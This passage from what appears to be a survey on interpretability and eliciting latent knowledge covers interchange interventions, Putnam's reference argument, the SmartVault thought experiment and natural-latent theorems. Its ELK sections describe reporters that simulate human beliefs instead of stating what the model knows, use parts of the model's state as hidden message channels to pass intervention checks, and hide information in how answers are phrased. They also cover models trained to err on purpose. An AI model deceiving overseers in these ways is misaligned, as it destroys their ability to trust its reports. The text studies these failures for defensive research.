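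The other main task was grammatical. After a sentence in which Juana and Kristi find a mango, the model should complete "Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has a single internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Sutter and colleagues looked for it in Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the 160-million and 410-million-parameter models learned the task. Yet nonlinear maps reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size, and did slightly worse on the small models after training. These results go beyond the theorem, because a random model can't do the task. The map itself probably learned the task.

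Geiger and colleagues connect the theorem to an old dispute about computation. Putnam and John Searle argued that almost any object performs any computation if we may match physical states to computational states freely. David Chalmers replied that an object performs a computation only if it has parts that match the computation's parts and have the right causal relations. Sutter's maps respect those causal relations, so Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem as a stronger version of Putnam and Searle's argument. The theorem means that a verifier can't treat a perfect score under intervention as evidence that a network has a concept unless something limits the map.

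### Swapped labels and cheap truth

Even a simple translation can leave the labels uncertain. Barbiero and colleagues call a model interpretable to a user if translating the model's answer always gives the same result as translating its inputs and letting the user work out the answer. In one of their examples, a model with Latin names for its concepts decides whether a digit is even. Shown a zero, it activates *unum* ("one"), leaves *nulla* ("zero") inactive and correctly concludes *par* ("even"). The two results agree if *unum* is translated as "zero" and *nulla* as "one", the reverse of their dictionary meanings. A verifier who trusted the names would mix up the two digits, and the model's correct answers about evenness would not reveal the mistake.

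Interventions can miss a similar swap. In the pairs task, suppose a verifier swaps the labels "match" and "mismatch" for both pairs. The final answer depends only on whether the two labels agree, so every interchange intervention still produces the predicted answer. The accuracy score is based only on final answers, so it doesn't change either. To find the mistake, the verifier has to check which inputs produce each value, for instance by showing the network two identical triangles.

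Barbiero and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison with labelled examples. They also require a sound translation to cover the same objects as the original term, so "red" can become *rubrum* but not *unum*. This applies the criterion of actual cases to a chosen set of objects, so a translation from "creature with a heart" to "creature with a kidney" would pass if the set contained only real animals.

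Putnam described a more general form of the problem. He pairs each thing with a partner, so that no two things share one. He then reinterprets every name to refer to the partner of its old referent, and every predicate to apply to the partners of the things it used to apply to. If Rex's partner is a teapot, "Rex is a dog" now means that the teapot is the partner of a dog, which is true. Every other sentence also keeps its truth value. If only the truth of people's sentences determines what their words refer to, the words could refer to almost anything. Worse, for almost any consistent set of beliefs, some choice of referents makes all of them true.

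A network trained to translate another network's activations into English can match words to the wrong representations and still fit its training data. Suppose it is trained only to match a person's answers. A thief has stolen a diamond from a vault and left a picture of it in front of the camera, so the person sees a diamond on the screen and believes it is still in the vault. The network being translated represents both the empty vault and the image on the screen. If the translator matches the word "diamond" to the representation of the image, the person's answer that the vault contains a diamond comes out true. The translator reports the network's representations accurately by its own dictionary, but that dictionary is wrong. More questions will rule out some wrong dictionaries, but not this one if people always judge by the screen.

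### What could justify a restriction

All these arguments depend on the freedom to choose strange maps or strange referents. The obvious reply is to forbid such choices, but that requires a reason other than that the permitted maps and referents give the answers people expect.

David Lewis replied to Putnam in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984). Lewis accepts that people can introduce a few new terms by describing their referents in words that already have a meaning, but he denies that a whole language could get its referents this way at once. Something else must make dogs a better candidate for the referent of "dog" than an arbitrary collection of objects, and Lewis proposes that some classes are more natural than others. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* explains that a property is more natural the shorter its definition in terms of perfectly natural properties. The correct interpretation balances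 naturalness against fit with how people use their words. According to *Lewis on magnetism*, the constraint is meant to make some sentences false that a reinterpretation would have made true. "The vault contains a diamond" could then be false, because a kind of crystal is a more natural referent for "diamond" than whatever looks like one on a certain screen.

The justification for preferring natural referents is disputed. Williams (2007) argues that the preference follows from Lewis's general account of why simple theories are better, and so needs no special assumption about meaning, but also describes conditions under which it selects the wrong referents. A verifier would also struggle to apply it, because nobody can write out the definition of "person" or "harm" in terms of fundamental physics, let alone compare its length with the alternatives. And even if naturalness is a good guide to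 what human words mean, it might be a bad guide to a machine's concepts. If an image model learned from mislabelled photographs to respond to dogs and foxes at dusk, a verifier who favoured natural referents would translate its concept as "dog" and miss the defect they were looking for.

Another approach is to ask which concepts are natural for the network. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) observes that "cat" and "car" seem to be genuine features of images, whereas "cat + car" seems to be a mixture of features. It notes that defining a feature as any function of the input would include all the mixtures, while defining it as something people understand would exclude any feature they don't. It finally suggests that a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. This definition relies on a prediction about networks instead of a judgement about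 the world's real divisions. Researchers can test the prediction only on the networks they have, and the definition would count "dog or fox at dusk" as a feature if large networks reliably learned it.

Researchers more often require *φ* to be linear. The main argument is that each layer of a network begins by taking weighted sums of the previous activations, so the network can easily use any information that a linear map can extract. A linear map is also less able to perform the task itself. In the largest Pythia model, the linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance, while the most complex nonlinear map was nearly perfect from the beginning. Sutter and colleagues say that this inclines them towards linear maps but that they can't formalize the intuition. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network's accuracy on the task, which suggests that they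 too can learn part of the task.

Whether networks represent concepts linearly is an empirical question. Geiger and colleagues describe small networks, trained to repeat sequences, in which a vector's direction encodes a symbol and its length encodes the symbol's position. But they know of no nonlinear representation of a causal variable in a pretrained large language model. Sutter and colleagues count the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle, as a nonlinear representation. Geiger and colleagues cite the same research as an example of a linear feature with several dimensions. The disagreement is partly about what "linear" means, but it affects which maps a verifier may use.

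A theorem in *Contravariance Theory* (2026) might provide a deeper reason to trust simple maps. It shows that if two networks' activations in adjacent layers agree up to a linear map, their individual neurons must also correspond, apart from order and scale, provided the task is hard enough and both networks make real use of their nonlinear steps. This makes it harder to dismiss simple agreement as a coincidence. However, the theorem compares two networks, and no similar result is available for a network and a person's concepts.

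Geiger and colleagues justify restrictions on the map by their use in prediction. They accept that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense even if the map is very complicated, because the map gives real control over the network's behaviour. But they deny that every such map explains the behaviour. If a child solves the pairs task with shapes and faces by comparing the pairs, the child should also be able to solve it with arrows. A good translation of a network should likewise let us predict what the network does with new kinds of input. The nonlinear maps in the grammatical task fail this test, since their accuracy was low when Sutter and colleagues tested them on names that hadn't appeared in training. Linear maps have had some success. In research that Geiger and colleagues cite, variables located with linear maps helped to predict whether a model would answer correctly on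 variants of a task, such as a question about prices in Turkish lira or Canadian dollars. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restriction to vary between tasks and between kinds of system.

This is the most useful justification for a verifier, whose purpose is to know what a system will do in new situations. It also doesn't automatically favour human concepts. If "dog or fox at dusk" predicts a model's behaviour better than "dog", the verifier should report the longer label. But if nobody tests the model at dusk, both labels will predict equally well and the shorter one will seem correct.

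## Eliciting what a model knows instead of what a human would guess

The example of the thief who leaves a picture in front of the camera comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report on how to train a translator whose answers people can't always check. The model in the example predicts what a camera will show. To predict well, it may have to represent things the camera doesn't show, such as a theft. Christiano, Cotra and Xu ask how to train the model to report those things.

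### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that guards a diamond with a camera and many mechanical devices, which an AI operates. One part of the AI, the *predictor*, takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera will record next. People judge whether the predicted videos look good, another model learns to imitate their judgements, and the AI carries out the actions whose predicted video that model scores highest.

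Many of these plans are too complicated for people to follow, so they can judge only the video. A plan that replaces the diamond with a fake, or covers the lens with a photograph, can score as well as one that stops the robber. Yet a model that correctly predicts the camera will show a diamond after a theft must somehow represent the tampering. More sensors would make tampering harder. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge) discusses the hope that an AI could help people design sensors or experiments that reveal tampering. But Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on this, since a good enough planner might fool every sensor.

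They add a *reporter* instead, a second output that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" The obvious way to train it is on questions about scenes simple enough for people to judge confidently, in the hope that it will also answer harder questions honestly.

### Two reporters that agree throughout training

To see how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the people each reason with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows, with rules that give the probability of each variable's values based on the values of the variables pointing to it. For example, in a small net, "a robber enters" points to "the diamond is in the vault", which points to "the camera shows a diamond". Someone who sees an empty pedestal on the camera can reason backwards along the arrows and conclude that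 a robbery is more likely. Real predictors are messier, but a method meant to work for any predictor has to work for a simple one.

The two nets contain different variables. The human net might have a variable for the diamond's location, with the values "inside the SmartVault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for every point (*x*, *y*, *z*) in space, which records what is there. A *direct translator* searches the points until it finds the diamond, then answers with whichever of the three human values covers those coordinates.

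A *human simulator* takes only the video and the actions from the predictor's variables and uses the human net to work out what a person would conclude from them. If *z* is the predictor's full internal state, *v* the video and *a* the actions, the translator computes *f(z)* and the simulator computes *g(v, a)*, where *g* stands for human inference. They would answer "Is the diamond in the vault?" as follows.

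| Situation | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in full view | No | No | No |
| A robber tampers clumsily with the camera | No | No | No |
| A robber tampers in a way nobody can notice | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes |

People can reliably label only the first three kinds of situation, so the training data contain only those. The two reporters give identical answers in those situations, so training does not favor the translator. If people sometimes mislabel situations, the simulator scores better than the translator because it reproduces their mistakes.

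*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) restates the difficulty in terms of cause and effect. It defines a solution as a training strategy that produces a capable agent who honestly reports its beliefs, including those about things its developers can't observe. In one example, an AI reads weather reports and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine affects the measurements in the reports, but the developers never see it, so it can influence their feedback only through the measurements. An AI that reports what the developers would conclude from the measurements can therefore earn as much reward as one that reports whether it is actually sunny.

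### Better labels

One remedy is to get the labels from someone who knows more than the observer. A person could operate the vault, try to fool a colleague who sees only the video and the actions, and then record what really happened. Suppose people could think of a hundred software flaws in the camera. The operator exploits flaw 9, while the observer considers only flaws 12, 17 and 90 and notices nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer then makes errors in training. But a reporter that imitates a more thorough person, who checks all hundred flaws, would match the operator's labels and still miss an attack that relied on a fact about transistors unknown to any human.

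AI assistants might teach people such facts, but this may take too much computation. Christiano and colleagues want a method that needs little more than training the original AI does. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains a network through many small adjustments, may acquire some knowledge with much less computation than any process people can follow. For instance, a model that explains why a protein folds as it does could take far more computation to train than one that only predicts the shape.

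People could also use a search to find the changes to their own Bayes net that would give the best predictions, and adopt those. They would then know as much as the predictor, but the new net might contain no variable for "diamond" or "robber", and they could use it to label only the video. Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens giving us a program that simulates our universe. We could run the program, but we would still have to work out which part of it represents us.

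The Alignment Research Center, which published the report, offered prizes for other ideas in early 2022. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. Some entrants suggested training a model on judgements *H(1)*, *H(2)*, …, *H(N)* from increasingly careful evaluators, hoping it would extrapolate to the truth. The model might instead learn to imitate a better evaluator, *H(M)*, whom a robber can still fool. Tagging each judgement with its number doesn't solve the problem, because the model may learn how people produced the data and behave badly when given a number that never appeared in it. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a similar method for language models, training them under oversight of varying quality and then asking for the answers an ideal evaluator would approve. The same doubt applies, because the training data doesn't show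 how an ideal evaluator differs from a very good one.

### Penalties on how the reporter works

Even if the data can't separate the two reporters, training might favour the translator because of how it computes its answers. A human simulator contains a whole model of human reasoning, whereas a translator needs only the meanings of a few terms. A penalty on complexity should therefore select the translator when the predictor is small. But translation can become more complicated as the predictor's net grows, while the human net stays the same size. If the predictor represents only physical fields, for example, the translator might have to work up from fields to atoms, molecules and then bodies to count the people in a room.

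Penalizing computation looks more promising, because the translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made, while the simulator has to work out what a person would think. But in a net with 10¹³ variables, finding and combining the relevant ones could take longer than simulating a person, unless the training questions require very hard inferences. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a clever choice of questions could give the translator a lasting advantage.

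"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalising a reporter for using results that the predictor computes late, since the simulator needs the finished video and the translator doesn't. Its counterexample is a robber who first makes the camera show an undisturbed room, and who will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the robber has tampered with the camera, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but still uncertain whether it will be stolen. The penalty would push a reporter to answer then that the diamond is safe.

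Another prize proposal was to penalise abrupt changes in the answers. Imagine a series of thefts in which the robber raises a screen showing a picture of the room, and raises it in half the time at each theft. In the tenth theft, the screen goes up between two frames of the video. The human simulator's answer switches from "no" to "yes" there, although the tenth theft hardly differs from the ninth. However, the proposal assumes that a small change in the predictor's state means a small change in the world. If the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, inserting "not" changes its state only slightly but greatly changes what that state describes, so an honest reporter's answers would be the ones that change abruptly.

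Interventions, which the previous section treated as a test of meaning, have a similar weakness. Abram Demski proposed changing the predictor's state just enough to alter one of the reporter's answers, rerunning the later computation, and asking people whether the other answers still make sense. A dishonest reporter could pass this test by using one part of the state as a message channel. If that part looks normal, the reporter simulates a person watching the video. If someone has altered it, the reporter treats the alteration as an instruction, such as "suppose the door was open", and simulates a person who supposes that. The smallest change that alters the answer would then be a change to that part, and the other answers would still seem reasonable.

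### Rewards for variable answers

Suppose two situations produce the same video, but the diamond is safe in only one of them. A human simulator gives the same answer in both, while a direct translator gives different answers. One could therefore reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's state even when the video stays the same.

A reporter can earn this reward without reporting what the state represents, by using the state as a *random seed*, an arbitrary number from which a program generates random-looking choices. The reporter estimates how likely each possible situation would seem to a person who had seen the video. It then uses the seed to pick one according to those probabilities and answers as if that were the real situation. If a person would put the chance of a hidden theft at 2%, the reporter says there was a theft for about 2% of the states that go with that video.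 All its answers are plausible, but the states for which it says there was a theft needn't be the ones that represent a theft.

Other entrants proposed rewarding answers for being useful, for example by training a second AI to reconstruct the predictor's state from them. A naive random seed would fail this test, because the second AI couldn't easily work backwards from the choices. But the reporter could hide information in how it phrases its answers or, if the rules prevent that, in claims about things that can't be determined from the video, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon. Alignment Research Center staff still gave prizes to versions that dealt with the phrasing trick, because the remaining counterexample requires an extra pessimistic assumption.

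These counterexamples don't show that a dishonest reporter is likely. Christiano and colleagues reject a strategy as soon as they can describe one coherent case in which it fails, because they want a strategy that works however capable AI becomes. At the time, Christiano put the chance that such a strategy exists at about 50%.

### Why ontology mismatch is the core of the problem

Most of the counterexamples work only if direct translation is complicated. If the predictor had a variable that meant "the diamond is in the vault", the reporter could copy its value. Copying would be simpler and quicker than simulating a person, so penalties on complexity or computation would select it. Direct translation becomes complicated when the answer depends on an intricate function of variables that don't correspond to anything people think about. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the competition announcement,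 names severe "ontology mismatches" of this kind as a feature that makes the problem hard.

Christiano and colleagues worry more about messy mismatches, in which the machine's variables are neither finer nor coarser versions of human ones and have no short description, than about ontological crises like the diamond maximiser's, where new physics replaces old. They don't know how much of the remaining problem is ontology identification, and say it could be 50% or 5%. Another difficulty is that the predictor may contain learned processes with goals of their own.

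The task covers only questions with a clear answer, which can exist even when the machine's concepts differ from ours. Suppose someone asks whether a chair is the one they sat on a minute ago, and the machine's model contains only constantly changing fields. The machine should say "yes" if the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it, but not if someone has swapped it for a lookalike. Or suppose people who blame flu on "miasma", meaning bad air, question a machine whose model includes viruses. If ten guests catch flu at a party, the machine should say miasma was present, because the virus causes the pattern that people use the word to explain. If a poisoner made the guests ill, it should say there was no miasma. In both examples, a correct translation preserves the reason things look as they do, even though no single variable in the machine means "same chair" or "miasma".

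### Can a finite set of easy cases guarantee a translation?

According to a general argument, no automatic method could guarantee a correct translation from a limited set of easy cases, because those cases don't contain the information needed to guarantee it.

1. People label a set *E* of easy cases correctly. The method uses these labels and a predictor to produce a reporter.
2. The method is safe, so the reporter never says "yes, the diamond is in the vault" when the diamond is gone. It may say "no" when the diamond is there.
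3. The method also generalises, so the reporter says "yes" in at least one case outside *E*.
4. Since every "yes" is reliable, people can add that case to *E*, train a new predictor and repeat the process.
5. If a suitable predictor exists at every stage, the process can stop only when it has covered every case.

The labels on the easy cases would then determine the labels on all the others, which seems impossible because some of those depend on what people care about. A treatment that turned a dog into its own mirror image, molecule by molecule, would leave all its organs looking healthy, but the dog would starve because mirror-image enzymes can't digest ordinary food. A mirror-image diamond, by contrast, would be as good as the original. Someone who had never heard of left- and right-handed molecules couldn't have put this difference into their labels for "healthy" and "diamond".

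The final step of the argument is weak because a suitable predictor may not exist at every stage, and even if one does, each round might add too little for the process to get far beyond the original cases. One can also object that the reporter doesn't have to settle unclear cases like the mirrored dog, since it can answer "no" when in doubt and a planner can use only plans that get a clear "yes". But the reporter must then correctly classify mirroring a dog as doubtful and turning it around as clear, which again depends on what people want from a dog.

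A more modest conclusion survives these objections. Two meanings of "healthy" can agree on all the easy cases but disagree about the mirrored dog. The method receives the same labels and the same predictor whichever meaning people have in mind, so it produces the same reporter. That reporter is safe under both meanings only if it answers "no" about the mirrored dog. A guaranteed reporter can answer "yes" only where "yes" is correct under every meaning that remains possible. If every meaning that fits the labels remains possible, there are no such cases outside *E*. Something else must rule out some meanings, such as a preference for simple translations or what the predictor has learned about people, and the guarantee is then only as good as the assumption that this rules out the right ones.

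### Experiments with models that hide the answer

A probe trained on easy cases might still work well in practice, though this isn't guaranteed. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes an early test in which Alex Mallen and colleagues trained language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". They made 96 of these "quirky" models using twelve datasets, some of them arithmetic. They then fitted probes to activations from Alice prompts, where the model's output agrees with the truth. A probe could fit this data by tracking either the truth or the output, much as a reporter can fit its training data by either translating what the model knows or simulating a person. The team tested the probes on Bob prompts, where the output and the truth differ.

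The score was AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best probes recovered 89% of the difference in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% when the test questions were also harder than the training questions. Probes on middle layers usually tracked the truth, but those on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Probes trained without labels did worse. A separate method that looks for unusual activations detected untruthful behaviour with an AUROC of 0.95.

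These results support the hope that probes can generalise from easy questions to hard ones. However, Mallen and colleagues had trained the same models to give the correct answers to Alice, so the models very likely had a usable representation of correctness. A later experiment has a similar limitation. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word that appeared in neither its training data nor its prompt. They recovered the word by questioning the model and by examining its activations, using sparse autoencoders and a tool that converts middle-layer activations into likely next words. But the secret was an ordinary word, so they didn't have to work out what an unfamiliar concept referred to.

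### Do hidden states know more than the model says?

Researchers had trained the models in those experiments to conceal something, but ordinary language models might also represent the right answer while giving a wrong one. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, looked for this in models' activations. They averaged the difference between the activations for right and wrong answers to fifty questions, which gave them a direction associated with correctness. They then ranked the possible answers to new questions by how strongly this direction was present in the activations. In five models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, this method beat choosing the answer the model rated most probable, by up to 32 percentage points on two collections of factual questions. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, its accuracy was 72–81%, compared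 with 29–40% when using the model's probabilities.

This comparison probably overstates the advantage of using the hidden states. The probability a model gives an answer depends partly on how common the wording is, so the model may give a correct but oddly phrased answer a low probability without representing it as false. On TruthfulQA, fifty labelled examples might also be enough to learn the style of the benchmark's true answers.

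Hidden states added much less in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026). In predicting whether a model's answer would be correct, a probe on hidden states was only 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best baseline that used features of the prompt, such as the question's category. For one group of questions it was 2.5 points less accurate, and all these differences were within the noise. One explanation in the paper is that a model's own computation determines whether it refuses a question, so its activations must encode the refusal, but whether an answer is correct depends on the world, and the model need not represent it. If a model doesn't represent the fact that its answer is wrong, a reporter has nothing to translate. The SmartVault case differs because its predictor can't predict the video correctly without representing the tampering.

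The experiments with quirky models and these studies of hidden states don't test what happens when a model's concepts differ from human ones. They all used questions that people could answer and looked for a human category, "correct". If a probe fails such a test, the model may lack the knowledge or may hold it in a form the probe can't extract. Even a successful probe could be a human simulator, because the people who wrote the labels were also right about the test questions. To distinguish a human simulator from a probe that reports what the model knows, experimenters would need questions that they can answer but their labellers get wrong, about something the model represents using concepts unlike those of either group.

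## Natural latents and guaranteed translation

Labels on easy cases leave more than one translation possible, so a guarantee also needs an assumption about which concepts a mind is likely to form. One such assumption is the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, under which very different minds that learn about the same environment will arrive at roughly the same concepts, because the environment makes some summaries much more useful than others. If the hypothesis holds for the concepts people care about, a verifier can expect to find them in a machine and ignore most of the strange alternatives.

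The way people learn words gives some support to the idea that different minds form similar concepts. A one-megabyte photograph consists of 8 million bits, so there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible photographs of that size. A learner who considered every possible way of sorting them into "dog" and "not dog" would need a label for each one. Yet babies learn a new word from a handful of examples. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out in *Natural Latents* that babies must therefore do nearly all the narrowing down of possible meanings before they hear the word. But babies and their parents have similar brains, and a machine's design may have little in common with either. Wentworth and Lorell therefore look for conditions that would guarantee a translation between two minds of any design.

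### Mediation and redundancy

The theorems concern two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a probabilistic model of the same environment. In an example from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice explains a list of numbers as rolls of one biased die, while Bob predicts them with a large neural network. They would offer the same odds on any bet about the numbers, but Bob's network may contain nothing that looks like the die's bias in Alice's model.

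Let *X₁* and *X₂* be two parts of the environment. The first assumption is that the agents give every combination of values the same probability:

*P_Alice(X₁, X₂) = P_Bob(X₁, X₂)*.

The second is that each agent's latent variable *mediates* between the parts. This means that the latent accounts for everything the parts have to do with each other, so that someone who knows its value learns nothing about one part by looking at the other. For a mediator *M*,

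*P(X₁, X₂ | M) = P(X₁ | M) P(X₂ | M)*.

A latent *R* is *redundant* if each part is enough by itself to work out its value, so that

*R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)*

for some functions *f₁* and *f₂*. Noise usually prevents this from holding perfectly. The approximate version requires *H(R | X₁)* and *H(R | X₂)* to be small, where *H(R | X)* is the average uncertainty about *R*, in bits, that remains for someone who knows *X*. A *natural latent* is one that both mediates and is redundant.

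Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. *X₁* and *X₂* are the positions and speeds of the molecules in two well-separated regions. The temperature is redundant because either region is enough to estimate it precisely. It also mediates, because collisions scramble everything else, so once the temperature is known, the molecules in one region reveal almost nothing more about those in the other. Many other variables meet only one condition. Whether the temperature is above 50 °C is redundant but doesn't mediate, since a reading of 80 °C in one region still predicts 80 °C in the other. The complete state of the first region mediates, because once it is known, the second region can't add any information about the first, but it isn't redundant, because it can't be worked out from the second region.

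### The two theorems

Wentworth and Lorell first prove that any mediator determines any redundant latent. Suppose *M* mediates and *R* is redundant, but *R* could still take two values once we know *M*. Looking at *X₁* would tell us which value *R* has. Since *X₂* must give the same value, we would learn something about *X₂* from *X₁*, which is impossible if *M* mediates. So *R* can have only one value for each value of *M*.

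The post *stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a short proof using entropy. With the errors included, the result is

*H(R | M) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | M) + H(R | X₁) + H(R | X₂)*.

The first term on the right is the information the two parts still share once *M* is known, which is zero for a perfect mediator. The other two terms measure how far *R* is from being perfectly redundant.

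The second theorem gives the condition under which Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator Bob uses. If her latent is natural, it is redundant, so the first theorem guarantees this. To prove the converse, Wentworth and Lorell note that Bob might use all of *X₁* or all of *X₂* as his latent, since both are mediators. Alice's latent must then be a function of *X₁* and also of *X₂*, which is the definition of redundancy. Therefore, among latents that mediate, only natural ones are guaranteed to have a translation. Others may still have one if Bob happens to use a suitable model. When both agents' latents are natural, each determines the other, and they differ only in the labels of their values.

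A concept doesn't have to mediate to benefit from the first theorem. "Above 50 °C" is redundant, so any mediator determines it.

### Two thousand coin flips

In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. She flips it in two batches of 1,000. The exact bias mediates perfectly between the two batches. The median of a batch, which shows only whether heads or tails came up more often, is almost redundant, because both batches usually have the same median.

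The first batch determines its own median, and the second leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about it. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair. If the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which covers 6% of the possible values, the median is close to a toss-up, so its uncertainty is nearly one bit. If we allow each batch an error of 0.058 bits, the theorem implies that someone who knows the exact bias is uncertain about the median by at most 0.12 bits. The first batch's error is actually zero, which tightens the bound to 0.058 bits. A direct calculation puts the uncertainty at about 0.04 bits.

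The bias therefore nearly determines the median, but knowing the median leaves the bias largely uncertain. The median also isn't a natural latent. If the first batch has 900 heads, we should expect about 900 in the second, and knowing only that the flips were mostly heads doesn't explain this.

Wentworth and Lorell say that the bias of a die is approximately natural between the two halves of a long series of rolls. The post *approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) measures the error and finds that, however long the series, either half alone lacks about half a bit of the information that the full series gives about the bias. Adding the other half doubles the data, which halves the variance of the estimate and so adds half a bit. For Carol's coin, the batches share roughly four bits, so the error is small in comparison. Longer batches share more, so the error matters less even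 though it never shrinks. By the stricter measure in the theorem, the error for the exact bias is infinite, because no number of flips determines all its decimal places. Rounding the bias solves that problem but leaves some correlation between the batches unexplained.

Noise of this kind rules out almost all exact natural latents. In an example from *two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026), two people hold copies of one random bit, and that bit is an exact natural latent. If a fresh random bit replaces the second copy 1% of the time, the copies still share 0.955 bits, but the two people can no longer compute anything informative from their own copies with results that are certain to match. For pairs of nearly identical measurements that follow a bell curve, the best compromise between mediation and redundancy still leaves errors of about a fifth of a bit.

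These calculations allow a latent to contain randomness of its own, but Wentworth and Lorell's theorems require a latent that the observables determine. Lorell (2026), in *redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, connects the two with a computer-checked proof, written with the help of language models. It shows that if a random latent is approximately natural, some function of the observables is too, with a total error at most 1,771 times as large. Others soon reduced this factor to 96, but a total error of 0.1 bits could still become 9.6 bits, which is more than many concepts contain. Lorell's numerical tests suggest that the true factor is about 2, which would make the result useful in practice.

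### Which way the guarantee runs

The theorem guarantees translation for the agent whose latent is natural. A designer who wants a machine to pursue a human concept can treat people as Alice and the machine as Bob. If the human concept is natural, it is a function of the machine's latents, so the designer has something to look for in the machine.

To state the machine's goal in human terms, a verifier needs the roles reversed, so that the machine's concept is natural, or at least redundant, and the human latents mediate. Suppose a machine that runs a gas tank represents every molecule in one region. By the theorem, temperature is a function of that representation, and the verifier may well find it there. But if the machine's goal is to keep certain molecules near the wall, the verifier can't tell from the temperature whether the machine has succeeded. Finding many human concepts inside a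 machine is therefore weak evidence that its goal can be expressed in those concepts.

Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect machines to use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so they expect a system with limited capacity to use it when predicting one part of the world from another. It is also the largest redundant latent, so a system that has to cope with losing any single input should tend to track it. They offer these reasons as intuitions, and both concern what a system represents, which may be much more than what it pursues.

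Even in the favourable direction, the theorem proves only that a function exists. In the exact case, one can compute it one value at a time by setting the machine's latent to that value, having the machine generate an example of *X₁* that fits, and asking a person to read the concept off the example. Every such example should give the same answer. But this requires knowing which internal quantities are the latents and how to run the model from them, and the person must be able to recognise the concept in *X₁*. Wentworth and Lorell say that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. The theorem also doesn't limit how complicated the function can be. Christiano and colleagues worried that a direct translator might be harder to learn than a simulation of a person, which could be true even for a perfectly natural concept.

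### When the machine predicts better than people

No two real agents make identical predictions, and *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows by example that agents with nearly the same predictions can have very different natural latents. In the example, a channel takes in a million random bits and puts out a million. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, and Bob is almost certain that it is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's theory a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in 10¹⁵. Alice's natural latent is the whole message, while Bob's is empty because he sees no correlation to explain. Both latents are natural to within about a billionth of a bit, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agents' predictions is only about 50 bits, yet the latents differ by a million bits.

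Alice and Bob would settle their disagreement by using the channel once, so this case is not a concern for agents that have learned from the same plentiful data. It is more relevant to situations that neither a machine nor its verifier has met, where they may hold different theories and nothing has corrected either. One partial repair builds a natural latent by redrawing each observable at random given the others. In the channel example, Alice's and Bob's versions still differ by about a million bits, but the two agents agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the channel. The general bound for this method gets worse as the number of observables grows. Another partial repair uses a latent that stays natural however the proportions of a mixture change. According to *a robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural*, such a latent is also natural for each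 distribution in the mixture.

Neural networks have a similar problem. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves, for a broad class of models, that two models can come arbitrarily close to the best possible fit and still have entirely dissimilar representations. In its experiments, some image classifiers performed about equally well but represented the images differently. The paper also defines a stricter distance between models' predictions and proves that models close by this measure have similar representations, up to certain linear maps. Wider networks trained on synthetic data were closer by this measure and had more similar representations. Similar test scores therefore don't establish that models' representations are similar enough for translation, though those of larger models may be more similar.

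A machine that predicts better than people breaks the assumption more systematically. But the agents have to agree only about *X₁* and *X₂*, so the guarantee can still cover ordinary furniture even when the machine is much better at predicting protein folding. In a field where the machine predicts better, translation does not work equally well in both directions.

We can look for a human concept in the machine by applying the first theorem to the machine's probabilities alone. People can read the concept off *X₁* in one way and off *X₂* in another. If the machine also assigns high probability to the two readings matching, its latents must determine the concept, even if it predicts everything else far better than people do. For example, a machine that models gases better than any physicist would still predict that two good thermometers in a sealed tank will agree. The argument fails when the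 machine's model includes cases where the readings differ, such as a thief fooling the camera in a vault but not the scales under the diamond.

Reading the machine's own concept requires the human latents to mediate under the machine's probabilities. But a machine often predicts better than people because it uses correlations they can't explain. Suppose a distant pump makes the whole tank vibrate faintly, and only the machine has detected this. The vibration shows up in both regions, so the machine's concept of it may be natural, but no existing human concept determines it. If the machine's goal concerned the vibration, the theorem would not guarantee a translation. A verifier is therefore most likely to lose the guarantee in fields where the machine predicts better than people.

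### Choosing the parts and explaining the correlations

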